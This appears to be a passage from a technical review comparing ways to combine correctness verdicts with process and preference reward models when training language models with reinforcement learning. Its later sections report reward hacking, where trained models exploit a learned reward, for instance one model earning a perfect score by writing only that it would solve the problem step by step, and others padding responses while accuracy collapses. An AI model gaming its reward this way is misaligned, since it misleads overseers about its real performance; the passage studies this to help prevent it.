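G3PO, the strict-priority method that Pronesti and colleagues propose, discards the size of the scores altogether. It sorts the responses in a group by verdict first and by process reward model score second. Responses that tie on both share the average of their ranks. With G responses and rank 1 for the best, the advantage is

A = 2 − (rank − 1) · 4 / (G − 1)

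so the advantages run from 2 down to −2 in equal steps. The rule borrows its spacing from GOPO, an earlier method that ranks responses by a single reward.

The table shows how the methods differ on the group of four responses from the theory section, where the correct responses have preference scores of 0.3 and 0.5 and the wrong ones have 0.9 and 0.2. The first four rows give the advantages after GRPO's standardization.

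| Method | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.5 | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.79 | −0.94 |
| HERO, h = 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.95 | −0.78 | −0.95 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 4 | 0.81 | 0.90 | −0.70 | −1.01 |
| G3PO | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

All five rows put both correct responses first. Only G3PO reinforces one of them three times as strongly as the other.

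#### Results in maths and medicine

Pronesti and colleagues report that G3PO averaged 42.1% across seven maths tests, compared with 37.4% for GRPO trained on the verdict. Both started from a model that averaged 28.0%. G3PO scored higher on every test, leading by 7.1 points on GSM8K and by 2.3 points on each of the two newest AIME exams.

They also trained a general 7-billion-parameter model on 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions, using a process reward model built for medicine. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 60.0% to 62.7% with GRPO and to 65.2% with G3PO. Ranking by the process reward model alone, as in GOPO, produced answers they could not parse.

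The third task was to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, the risk that a trial's methods distort its results. The model reads the trial's paper and answers "low", "high" or "unclear". Over three test sets, G3PO averaged 59.5%, GRPO 57.7% and GOPO 54.7%, up from 35.0% before training. Most of G3PO's lead over GRPO came from one test set, and on another the two were level. A specialised method that checks individual steps of the assessment against known answers scored slightly higher than G3PO, at 60.8%.

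A further test used open-ended medical questions, which the models had not trained on. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. G3PO met 48.1% of the weighted criteria, GRPO 45.4% and GOPO 19.1%. The gain from multiple-choice training carried over to answers with no single correct form. GOPO's low score may be partly due to unparsable output, which it also produced on the multiple-choice tests, because the grader treated a missing answer as empty.

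These medical results compare using two signals with using one. Pronesti and colleagues tested weighted sums of the signals only in maths, so the medical gains could come from adding a process reward model in any form.

#### What made the updates steadier

G3PO's gradient norms had a slightly higher median than GRPO's but, as noted earlier, far fewer spikes. Pronesti and colleagues also tracked how far each model moved from its starting point and how varied its output remained:

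| | KL divergence from the starting model | Entropy, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| G3PO | 0.016 | 0.27 |
| GOPO | 0.024 | 0.30 |

G3PO's higher accuracy therefore did not require a larger departure from the starting model, nor a loss of variety.

Pronesti and colleagues point to G3PO's cap on advantages to explain GRPO's larger gradient norms. G3PO's advantages never exceed 2, whereas GRPO can give a single correct response in a group of G an advantage of up to (G − 1)/√G, which is very large when the group is large. But training used groups of eight, where GRPO's maximum is only about 2.5. An advantage 25% above G3PO's cap cannot by itself produce gradient norms five times the median.

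Another possible explanation is uniform groups, in which every response gets the same verdict. When GRPO trains on the verdict alone, these groups contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, so the size of that part depends on how many groups in the batch have mixed verdicts. G3PO gets a full-size signal from nearly every group, because the process reward model still ranks responses with the same verdict. If that is the cause, training on a weighted sum of the two rewards should also be steadier than training on the verdict alone.

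### Is strict priority the reason G3PO did better?

Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's gains to the strict priority it gives the correctness verdict, but their own comparison makes this doubtful. By the condition they derive, a weighted sum with w = 0.8 and preference scores between 0 and 1 also ranks every correct response above every wrong one, yet it scored 39.5%, 2.6 points below G3PO.

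Their equal-weight sum is further evidence that ranking wrong responses above correct ones does no serious harm. A weight of λ = 1 also prevents such inversions, yet the equal-weight sum scored only 37.5%. GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately and can rank wrong responses above correct ones, scored 37.6%.

G3PO changes the spacing between advantages. In a group of eight, neighbouring ranks are always 0.57 apart, whether the process reward model's scores differ by 0.5 or by 0.001, and the gap between the worst correct response and the best wrong one is the same size. The preference order therefore has much more influence than it does under the sum at λ = 4. When half the group is correct, about 24% of the variance in G3PO's advantages comes from differences between responses with the same verdict. Under the sum at λ = 4, the share is around 2%, assuming the preference scores have a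 standard deviation of 0.25 and are uncorrelated with the verdict.

The spacing also changes which responses training encourages. If two of eight responses are correct, G3PO gives them 2 and 1.43 and gives the two best wrong responses 0.86 and 0.29, so training makes those wrong responses more likely. If six are correct, the two correct responses that the process reward model scores lowest get −0.29 and −0.86, so training makes them less likely. The sum at λ = 4 would do neither, because a wrong response in the first group would need a preference score more than 1 above the group's average to be encouraged, and a correct response in the second would need a score more than 1 below its group's average to be discouraged.

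G3PO also reinforces wrong responses on hard problems, yet it scored highest. It is therefore harder to attribute the weak results of low-weight sums to the wrong responses they reinforce.

Giving the preference signal more influence doesn't fully explain the gain either. Under the same assumptions, preference supplies about 20% of the variance in the equal-weight sum, close to its share in G3PO, yet the equal-weight run scored 4.6 points lower. Ranking alone also doesn't help reliably. With the process reward model as the only signal, GOPO, which uses ranks, scored 37.1%, and GRPO, which uses standardized scores, scored 36.4%. With the verdict as the only signal, GOPO scored 36.0% and GRPO scored 37.4%. The second comparison may be unfair to ranking, because a rule that gives every response its own rank has to order tied responses arbitrarily.

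G3PO's advantages are also larger, with an average square of 1.71 in a group of eight, against 0.88 for GRPO. Using larger advantages resembles training with a higher learning rate. This probably matters little here, because the optimizer Pronesti and colleagues used largely cancels any constant change in gradient size.

There is a serious possibility that G3PO's lead in maths is due to chance, because all the maths results come from one training run per method. If repeated runs of the same method differed with a standard deviation of 1 point on the seven-test average, two equally good methods would end up at least 2.6 points apart about once in fifteen comparisons. G3PO's lead on all seven tests does not rule out chance, because every test compared the same two trained models, and a lucky run could score well on all seven.

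A direct test would keep G3PO's order but space the advantages as the weighted sum does, and repeat both versions with several seeds. Until someone runs it, the maths results suggest that G3PO is promising, but they don't show that it works because of strict priority.

### Using the process reward model only when every response fails

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, gives the preference signal an even smaller role. If a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, training uses the verdict alone, as in GRPO. If every response is incorrect, a gate opens and training uses scores from a process reward model instead. The gate stays closed when every response is correct, because the model has already solved the problem.

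Behind the gate, VeriGate adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, so a failed response with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets step credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. VeriGate then standardizes the credits over all the steps in the group and applies each step's result to every token in that step. The sum is meant to reward steps that lead to good later steps. But it also favours early steps that are no better than later ones. For example, three steps that each score 0.5 get credits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

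The gate opens often. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 41.7% of MATH prompts, only a slightly smaller share than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the larger model failed every attempt at 79.2% of prompts and the smaller at 82.9%.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. These figures match the averages of the relative gains on six tests. The average score rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model (3.0 percentage points) and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger (1.6 points). About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, where it solved about ten more problems out of what is probably 83, judging by the reported scores.

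Their other runs with the smaller model help to show which part of the method matters. The averages below cover the same six tests.

| Training signal | Gate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, GRPO | – | 24.8 |
| Verdict, Dr. GRPO | – | 26.6 |
| One process score per response | No | 10.0 |
| One process score per response | Yes | 26.7 |
| Step credits | No | 21.7 |
| Step scores without later steps | Yes | 25.3 |
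| Step credits (VeriGate) | Yes | 27.8 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference between the runs that use a process reward model. Training on one process score per response failed badly without the gate, but with it came within about a point of VeriGate's more elaborate credits. Because the runs without a gate also had no correctness verdict, the comparison shows that keeping the verdict helps, but not whether a gate works better than a weighted sum.

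Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects a response-length bias, reached 26.6% without a process reward model. This simpler change therefore achieves more than half of VeriGate's lead over ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues don't report results for the two changes combined, so we don't know whether the gains are additive.

#### What a model can learn from failed attempts

Results from VeriGate and HERO both suggest that grading wrong answers is useful. Agrawal and colleagues tested this more directly by training the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH prompts that it still failed every time after an epoch of GRPO. Training on the verdict averaged 14.9% on the six tests, while VeriGate averaged 24.7%, nearly matching ordinary GRPO on the whole training set.

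Yet the model hardly learned to solve the training prompts, and the verifier's reward on them stayed close to zero throughout. It must have learned something more general from the graded failures than the solutions to those problems. Agrawal and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of better reasoning habits. The model may also have learned something simpler, such as finishing within the limit of 512 tokens. Separating the test failures into wrong answers and unfinished ones would help distinguish these explanations.

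### Filtering out responses on which the signals disagree

HERO and G3PO rank a correct answer above every wrong one, even if the correct answer was a lucky guess. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a training run. The problem is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if all the coins were genuine. It draws meaningless conclusions from the result but still gives the correct answer of two.

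Their method, PROF, uses the process reward model to decide which responses to train on, and the verdict alone to reward them. The model generates more responses than it needs. PROF then splits them by verdict and chooses how many to keep on each side, as close to equal numbers as possible. Among the correct responses, it keeps those with the highest average step scores and drops those with only one step or too many. Among the incorrect ones, it either picks at random or aims to keep those with the weakest reasoning. (Taken literally, the formula in the published algorithm would keep the wrong responses with the highest step scores, which is the opposite of what the paper describes.)

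If 10 of 16 responses are correct and the method keeps 8, it keeps the best 4 of the 10 correct ones and 4 of the 6 wrong ones. If only 2 are correct, it keeps both, however poor their reasoning. The filter can therefore remove lucky guesses only when there are more correct responses than it keeps.

Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge the reasoning. Of the correct responses, 26.3% contained flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of the correct responses with the lowest process scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is better than chance but far from precise. It lowers the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning from about 26% to 18%.

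Ye and colleagues report that PROF improves accuracy by almost 2% over the alternatives with the same amount of computation. They argue that filtering is safer than adding process scores to the reward, because the model gets no direct reward for a higher process score. Training still somewhat favors higher process scores, since a correct response with a high score is more likely to pass the filter and be reinforced.

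PROF uses the process reward model in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, to choose the cleanest examples of each. In an all-wrong group, the responses PROF keeps still have identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. VeriGate uses the process reward model only in such groups. The two methods could in principle be combined, with PROF filtering the mixed groups and VeriGate assigning step credits in the all-wrong ones.

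## When each signal is applied during training

HERO, G3PO and VeriGate each apply the same rule throughout training. Developers can also change the balance between correctness and preference as training goes on, and there are arguments for shifting it toward either one.

### Two arguments for opposite schedules

One argument for lowering the relative weight of correctness over time is that a weak model needs firm guidance first, and style and helpfulness can wait until it solves problems reliably. Liu and colleagues reduced their anchor's weight from 2.5 to 1.0 for this reason. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the order of stages in DeepSeek-R1 the same way: rule-based rewards strengthen reasoning while it is still fragile, and learned preference rewards become feasible only once it is solid.

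The other argument favours lowering the weight on the learned reward as training proceeds. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SophiaVL-R1* that early in training, sound reasoning does not always lead to the right answer, and poor reasoning occasionally reaches it by chance. In one of their examples, a model makes a mistake in a geometry problem and gets 22.33. This is not one of the four options, so the model picks 6, which happens to be correct. The verdict gives this response the same reward as a proper solution, while their learned reward gives it 0.2 and a proper solution 0.9. Later in training, the verdict becomes a better guide, and the model has had more time to find responses that the learned reward overrates.

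The arguments for early and late use partly concern different correctness terms. When all of a weak model's attempts fail, it can still learn from an anchor, but with a verdict it can learn only from the learned score. One can therefore consistently favor using anchors early and verdicts late. Exploitation also depends on how long the model trains against a learned reward, and a short final stage limits that time as effectively as fading the reward out early.

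### A direct comparison on school maths

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tried both directions on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. The "hard" reward is 1 for an exactly correct answer, with a small bonus for the right format and a cap of 1 on the total. The "graded" reward adds up how close the number is, how probable the model finds its own text, how much the response looks like reasoning (its length, step words and maths symbols), and whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. At training step t, the scheduled reward is

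R = w(t) · R_hard + (1 − w(t)) · R_graded, where w(t) = (t − 50) / (150 − 50) between steps 50 and 150

The share w is 0 before step 50 and 1 after step 150. In the reverse schedule, w goes from 1 to 0. In the first schedule, λ is 1 at step 100, 3 at step 125 and 9 at step 140.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Step of peak accuracy | Stability score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 40% | 5 | 0.862 | 0.287 |
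| Graded only | 28% | 4 | 0.911 | 0.589 |
| Graded, then hard | 33% | 4 | 0.755 | 0.588 |
| Hard, then graded | 33% | 4 | 0.904 | 0.589 |

Training on correctness alone did best, and the direction of the schedule made no difference. But the lead over the schedules was only seven problems out of 100, about one standard error, and Sahoo used a single seed. The hard-only run and the run that began with the hard reward had the same reward and seed for the first 50 steps but peaked at different steps, so they had already diverged by chance.

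Timing is a bigger problem, because every run reached its peak accuracy by step 5 and the schedules only began to change the reward at step 50. They could affect how much of that accuracy the model kept, but not how the model gained it. It is also unclear what the logged rewards measure. Both scheduled runs averaged almost exactly the same reward as the graded run, even though the hard reward made up half of their total weight and averaged less than half as much as the graded reward when used alone. Either the log records only the graded reward or the schedules did not work as described.

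Even a clean result would be weak evidence about preference signals, because Sahoo wrote the graded reward by hand and a learned reward model would have different faults. The handwritten reward includes a measure of correctness, and some of its other parts are easy to game. Sahoo notes that a model might insert "first" and "second" without any real logic.

The stability score is 1 / (1 + variance of the reward). A model that always received the same reward would score 1, however bad its answers were, and a nearly all-or-nothing reward tends to vary more than a graded one. Accordingly, the least accurate run had the best score. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the score can't fall below 0.8. The 0.755 in the table must therefore come from something other than the capped reward.

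### Fading out a learned reward

Fan and colleagues tested a fading reward on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, for 1,500 steps of GRPO. A smaller model scored the reasoning in each response from 0 to 1, regardless of the answer. It had learned to do this from about 157,000 scores given by a much larger model, so here the preference signal is another model's opinion of the reasoning. With c for the outcome reward and p for the reasoning score, the total is

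R = c + γ · 0.3 · e^(−t/1500) · p

The factor γ measures trust in the reasoning scores. It is 1 if the correct responses in the group have an average reasoning score at least as high as that of the wrong ones. Otherwise it is e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two averages. If the wrong responses average 0.3 higher, the reasoning score still keeps 74% of its weight.

The fade is also gentle. The weight on the reasoning score falls from 0.3 to 0.11, so with full trust λ rises from 3.3 to 9.1. When verdicts are all-or-nothing, both values of λ are high enough that every correct response ranks above every wrong one, so the schedule only changes how much the reasoning score matters among responses with the same verdict.

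| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | MMBench | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 83.4 | 68.2 |
| With reasoning score, constant weight | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 82.6 | 67.4 |
| With reasoning score, fading weight | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 69.1 |
| Fading weight and trust factor | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 85.4 | 70.3 |

At a constant weight, the reasoning score made the model slightly worse than one trained on outcomes alone. Fading the score out improved results on all six tests that give a percentage, by 1.7 points on average. Fan and colleagues suggest that without the fade-out, the model would over-exploit the reasoning score.

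That may be right, but the fading weight also averages 0.19 over the whole run instead of 0.3, so the model received less of the reasoning score in total. Fan and colleagues didn't test a constant weight of 0.19, which might have done as well, or a weight that rose from 0.11 to 0.3, which would have shown whether the direction matters.

A straight-line fade between the same two weights scored 1.1 points lower than the exponential fade on MathVista and 1.3 lower on MMBench, although their weights never differ by more than about 0.02. Such a small difference in weight is unlikely to have had so large an effect, so differences of about a point probably reflect chance. The 2.8-point gain from fading on MathVista is therefore more convincing than the 1.1-point gain on MMBench.

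GRPO's standardization also limits the effect of fading the reasoning score's weight. When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, the score has the same effect whether its weight is 0.3 or 0.11. Such groups become more common as a model improves, so the reasoning score can gain influence late in training even as its weight falls, contrary to the schedule's purpose. Skipping groups with identical outcomes late in training would prevent this.

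### The order of stages in released models

Developers of released models usually change the signal in stages. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning that used only rule-based rewards. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps and included general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400. The developers set this limit because they had found that more steps with a learned preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

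This recipe fits both arguments. Preference training comes after correctness training, in line with the first argument, and the survey's explanation that reasoning has to be solid first accounts for this order. The developers cut the preference phase short because of the danger described in the second argument.

Correctness rewards continued after preference rewards began. In the last 400 steps, reasoning prompts still received rule-based rewards, while either a helpfulness or a safety reward model scored responses to general prompts. The paper writes the total reward as a sum, but each prompt gets only the terms that apply to it, so the mix of prompts sets the balance between correctness and preference, rather than a coefficient λ. From the first stage onwards, the developers also rewarded readability, measured as the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered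 coding performance in a test on a smaller model. A program can count those words, so this preference did not need a learned reward.

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, separated the signals even more strictly when training a 10-billion-parameter model for images and text. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the first 600 iterations used tasks with checkable answers. The next 300 used open-ended prompts, with any question that had a definite answer removed. During this stage, a reward model compared each response with one from a stronger model, and penalties discouraged invented references, overconfidence and switching between languages. The last 500 iterations returned to checkable tasks and trained the model to combine several of its own attempts into one answer.

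Preference training accounted for 300 of the 1,400 iterations and about 18% of the sampled responses. The developers say they returned to correctness at the end to help the model make better use of extra computation when answering. This might also repair damage from the preference stage, but they don't give that as the purpose.

Other models are also often trained with learned rewards last. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages. The first three use mostly right-or-wrong rewards, and the last uses a reward model's score to shape general behaviour. According to *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, then a stage that combined its abilities, then general reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that the larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed DeepSeek-R1's recipe.

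A final preference stage can be very short. The model described in *Rufus-Air* (2026) is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of training on a reward model's score with a length penalty. In that work, training on an unfiltered set of preference prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding. Mellum2's developers avoided this problem by not using a learned reward. A program checked the responses to every prompt in their reinforcement learning, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists as an advantage that noise from a reward model could not dominate the gradient.

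#### Preference training first

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used the opposite order for Nvidia models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained on human preferences first, then in separate stages on instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. They report that preference training did much more than change style, because it made responses less wordy and so improved reasoning. Later stages rarely undid earlier gains. Over all the reinforcement learning stages, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard (a test of open-ended answers), 7.3 on AIME 2025 and 14.4 on a coding test.

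This does not contradict the argument that weak models need correctness first, because these models were not weak. Supervised training had already taught them to reason, partly on code solutions written by a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller one solved about 84% of AIME 2024 problems before any reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no such training, started at 15.6%. For models that can already reason, training on preference first may even be safer, because long training on verifiable tasks afterward can correct bad habits learned from the reward model.

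Training reports like these are good evidence of what developers did, and that it was compatible with a strong final model, but they can't show what another order would have produced. Wang and colleagues tested their models after every stage, but those scores only show what each stage added after the ones before it. Maths training might have added more or less if it had come first. Comparing their models with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because the starting models, data and sizes all differ. The missing experiment would run the same stages in both orders from one starting model, with the same number of steps.

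The reasons given for this timing deserve different amounts of trust. DeepSeek's reason for stopping at 400 steps is based on something it observed in training. The survey's claim that preference rewards only became feasible after the reasoning stages is an interpretation, and evidence from Nemotron-Cascade suggests that feasibility depends on how well the model already reasons, however it learned to.

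### Letting performance set the weight

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond if the model learns faster or slower than expected. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a target instead and adjusts the weight according to whether the model meets it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the standard form. Some rewards have fixed weights, and each reward with a target has a multiplier that rises when the model misses the target and falls when it exceeds it. For a target pass rate μ and a current pass rate s, the update for correctness would be

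λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (μ − s) )

where η sets the speed. With a target of 90% and η = 0.5, a pass rate of 70% raises λ by 0.1, and a pass rate of 95% lowers it by 0.025. Under the odds formula, the λ that reaches a given target depends on how accurate the model would be after training on preference alone, which developers rarely know. A multiplier can find the right value by trial.

Moskovitz and colleagues applied the idea to over-optimized rewards in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an adapted version of their method. This version first trains models to maximise the reward model's score and uses a more trustworthy evaluation to find the score beyond which further gains no longer reflect real improvement. It then trains again, aiming for that score instead of the maximum. The multiplier on the reward can range from −1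 to 1, so it can push the score down as well as up. In the original version, the multiplier adjusted slowly and stayed high for too long after the model had reached the target. The later paper replaced the smooth limit on the multiplier with a simple cut-off to make it respond faster.

Adding a multiplier λ to GRPO could create a similar delay. If every response to the hard prompts is wrong, the pass rate stays low and λ keeps rising, even though it has no effect in those groups. By the time the model starts to solve some of those prompts, λ may be far higher than it needs to be. A cap on λ would limit how far it overshoots.

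*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the guarantees for multiplier methods hold only on average over the models produced during training, and developers can't release an average of large models. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm is above a limit. The equivalent for correctness would be a constant λ that applies only while accuracy is below the target.

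#### An adaptive weight against fixed ones

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed weights, though it does not balance correctness against preference. Their method, DAPO-V, trains models to answer questions about images and penalises wrong answers more heavily on questions where people find errors hard to spot. Five volunteers judged each item, and the difficulty d is the share who got it wrong. With f for the fraction of training questions that have such judgements, the advantage of a response is

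A = ( 1 + λ · d / f ) · ( c − average c in the group )

The multiplier changes how strongly the model learns from one question compared with another, but never the ranking of responses to a question. With λ = 1 and judgements for two-thirds of the questions, a question that three of five people misjudge gets an update 1.9 times the usual size. Pang, Ye and colleagues had to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would have cancelled the multiplier.

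After each update, λ rises if the average error rate, weighted by d, is above a budget of 0.1, and falls if it is below. Each cell gives accuracy on all questions, then on those with hard-to-spot errors.

| Weight | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 70.0 / 44.5 | 77.8 / 58.9 | 77.3 / 56.8 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.5 | 72.3 / 47.1 | 78.8 / 60.7 | 77.4 / 57.0 |
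| Fixed, λ = 1 | 73.6 / 50.7 | 77.5 / 59.6 | 78.5 / 63.8 |
| Adaptive | 72.8 / 54.2 | 78.3 / 64.7 | 79.0 / 65.1 |

The adaptive weight did best on the hard-to-spot errors for all three models, but a fixed weight gave higher overall accuracy on both Qwen models. Pang, Ye and colleagues call this a trade-off. The best fixed weight also differed between the two Qwen models, which is a reason to adjust the weight automatically.

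It is less clear that adjustment itself produced the gains. On the test questions, all three adaptive models still exceeded the budget, with weighted error rates of 0.11 to 0.15. If they also exceeded it in training, λ was rising most of the time and may have ended well above 1, in which case a higher fixed weight might have worked as well. But accuracy on the hard-to-spot errors was 3 to 5 points lower with a budget of zero, where λ can never fall, than with a budget of 0.1. Too much weight evidently does harm here, and the larger budget helped to avoid it.

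### How long a warm-up should last

Even if one signal should come first, someone has to decide when to switch. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE* with simulated robots, where repeated runs take less compute than with language models. In their main task, a robot arm handles a cabinet and success is rare at first. One reward gives credit for partial progress, and the other is closer to the real goal. Training on the goal reward from the start gave a peak success score of 0.215, averaged over eight seeds, and a final score of 0.022. Starting with the progress reward and switching after a warm-up of 50 raised these to 0.389 and 0.163. Doubling the warm-up to 100 lost most of the gain in peak score, giving 0.233 and 0.089.

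They conclude that no fixed warm-up is best throughout, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the length of the warm-up matters. In two further sets of rewards, written by language models, a warm-up of 50 again beat no warm-up, by 0.207 to 0.145 and by 0.639 to 0.211. But for the first of these sets, a selection made on separate seeds favoured no warm-up. On an easier balancing task, every method reached the maximum, so a warm-up could not improve the result.

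The paper's own method, RHyVE, makes several copies of the partly trained model, trains each briefly on a different reward and compares the results on a common measure of success. The comparison was unreliable while the robot was still poor at the task, because it had not yet reached the situations where the rewards differ. Simpler rules that switched rewards based on recent performance did badly, peaking at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.389 for the fixed switch. Feedback therefore does not guarantee a better schedule, at least when the measurements are noisy.

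The same test would work for a language model. A developer could copy a checkpoint, train the copies for a short time at different values of λ and compare their accuracy on held-out problems. Testing three values at four checkpoints would take twelve short runs and would show whether the best value changes during training. The developer would also have to compare response quality, because accuracy alone would favour high values of λ.

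## What happens when training continues and the learned reward is exploited

A model takes time to learn which outputs a learned reward overrates, so a run that stops early may show no sign of the problem. In one run by Tao and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 80% at step 100 to close to zero at step 150.

Early in training, many of the changes that raise the reward model's score are real improvements, such as finishing the solution or avoiding arithmetic slips. Once the model has made most of them, exploiting the reward model's errors becomes an easier way to raise the score. *PRISM* (2026) reports this pattern in training that used only a process reward model. Accuracy rose at first and then dropped suddenly, while the process score kept rising.

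To catch this, developers need to track the learned reward, true accuracy and response length over the whole run. The learned reward alone is misleading, because it can be at its highest while accuracy collapses. Accuracy is easy to track where answers are known, since a verifier can log verdicts even when the reward doesn't use them. Length often changes at the same time, but it can rise or fall. In the experiments below, one process reward model led to answers twice as long and another to answers of two words.

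If researchers save the model every 50 steps and report only the best checkpoint, their results won't show a later collapse.

### One reward model and four sets of prompts

Tao and colleagues trained a language model on scores from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, with no correctness verdicts in the reward. They repeated the run on four sets of problems.

| Training problems | Mean reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
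|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | From below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Half hard, half easy to check | Past 35 | About 80% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Easy to check | Slower, steadier rise | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| DAPO, another easily checked set | Moderate rise | Steady at 75–78% |

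The reward model was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the problems. AceMath-7B-RM, like most reward models for maths, was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its scores may be less reliable on other kinds of answer. That would give the model being fine-tuned more errors to exploit.

The hard-to-check problems may also have been harder to solve. Tao and colleagues put a problem in that set if a generated answer failed the rule-based checker, which can happen because the answer is wrong or because its format is unusual. When nearly every rollout is wrong, the highest-scoring one is usually wrong too, and GRPO reinforces it. On easier problems, the highest-scoring rollout is more often correct. Tao and colleagues checked this on rollouts from one training step on easily checked problems. In half of the groups with mixed verdicts, a correct response outscored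 a wrong one at least 92% of the time. In about one group in seven, the reward model did little better or worse than chance.

Training on hard problems with plain numerical answers would distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, this learned reward was least safe when a checker failed or every attempt was wrong, which is when developers most want a learned reward.

The settings that Tao and colleagues list for Qwen3-4B-Base include no KL penalty. According to the odds formula, without this penalty nothing limits how far the model moves towards the highest-scoring response. Its absence may explain why accuracy fell all the way to zero, but it can't explain why two runs collapsed and two did not.

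The collapse doesn't appear in the main results, which list 79.6% on MATH-500 for training with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems. That score probably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. (The run on mixed problems has the same scores as this one on all four easily checked tests, so one row may be a copying error.) HERO's 1.7-point lead on those tests is therefore probably over the reward model at its best, and a comparison at step 150 could look very different.

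### Three times the usual training, with verdicts in the reward

Pronesti and colleagues tested whether a correctness term prevents this kind of failure. They trained on MATH for three times as long as usual, once with G3PO, which ranks responses by verdict first, and once with GRPO, using the plain sum of the verdict and the process score as the reward (λ = 1).

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Mean process score | Mean length in tokens |
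|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Plain sum | Three times usual | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times usual | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Both models learned to exploit the process reward model. Under the plain sum, the process score rose by 0.26 and responses became 2.4 times as long, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Under G3PO, the score rose by 0.13, responses became 1.9 times as long, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

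The same process reward model has led to much worse results when used without verdicts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on that reward model's scores, which reached a perfect reward within 100 steps and an accuracy of 0%. It had learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step, a statement that contains no mistakes. The model was small and the problems came from AIME 2024, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Even so, the contrast suggests that the correctness term in both of Pronesti and colleagues' runs limited the loss of accuracy but did not stop the exploitation.

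The evidence that strict priority limits this exploitation better than a sum is weaker. The two falls in accuracy differ by 1.1 points, and the maths results come from a single seed. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the difference to G3PO never letting the process score lift a wrong response above a correct one. But the plain sum at λ = 1 also prevents this when the scores lie between 0 and 1. When verdicts are mixed, the preference signal also has a similar share of the influence in both methods, estimated earlier at about 20% for the sum and 24% for G3PO. There is no obvious reason why ranking should halve the rise in the process score, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with other seeds.

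A run of the same length on verdicts alone would also help, because some of the lost accuracy may come from training on the same problems three times rather than from the process reward model.

A weight that looks harmless in a sweep of runs of the usual training length may be too low for a longer run. The plain sum's process score and response length were almost the same as G3PO's at the usual training length, and differed only later.

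### Verdicts on a tenth of the prompts

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, looked for the cause of such failures in how training turns step scores into credit. The usual rule, which VeriGate also follows, credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, where the negative score marks a mistake. Their credits are then 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so the mistaken step gets positive credit and the first step gets the most.

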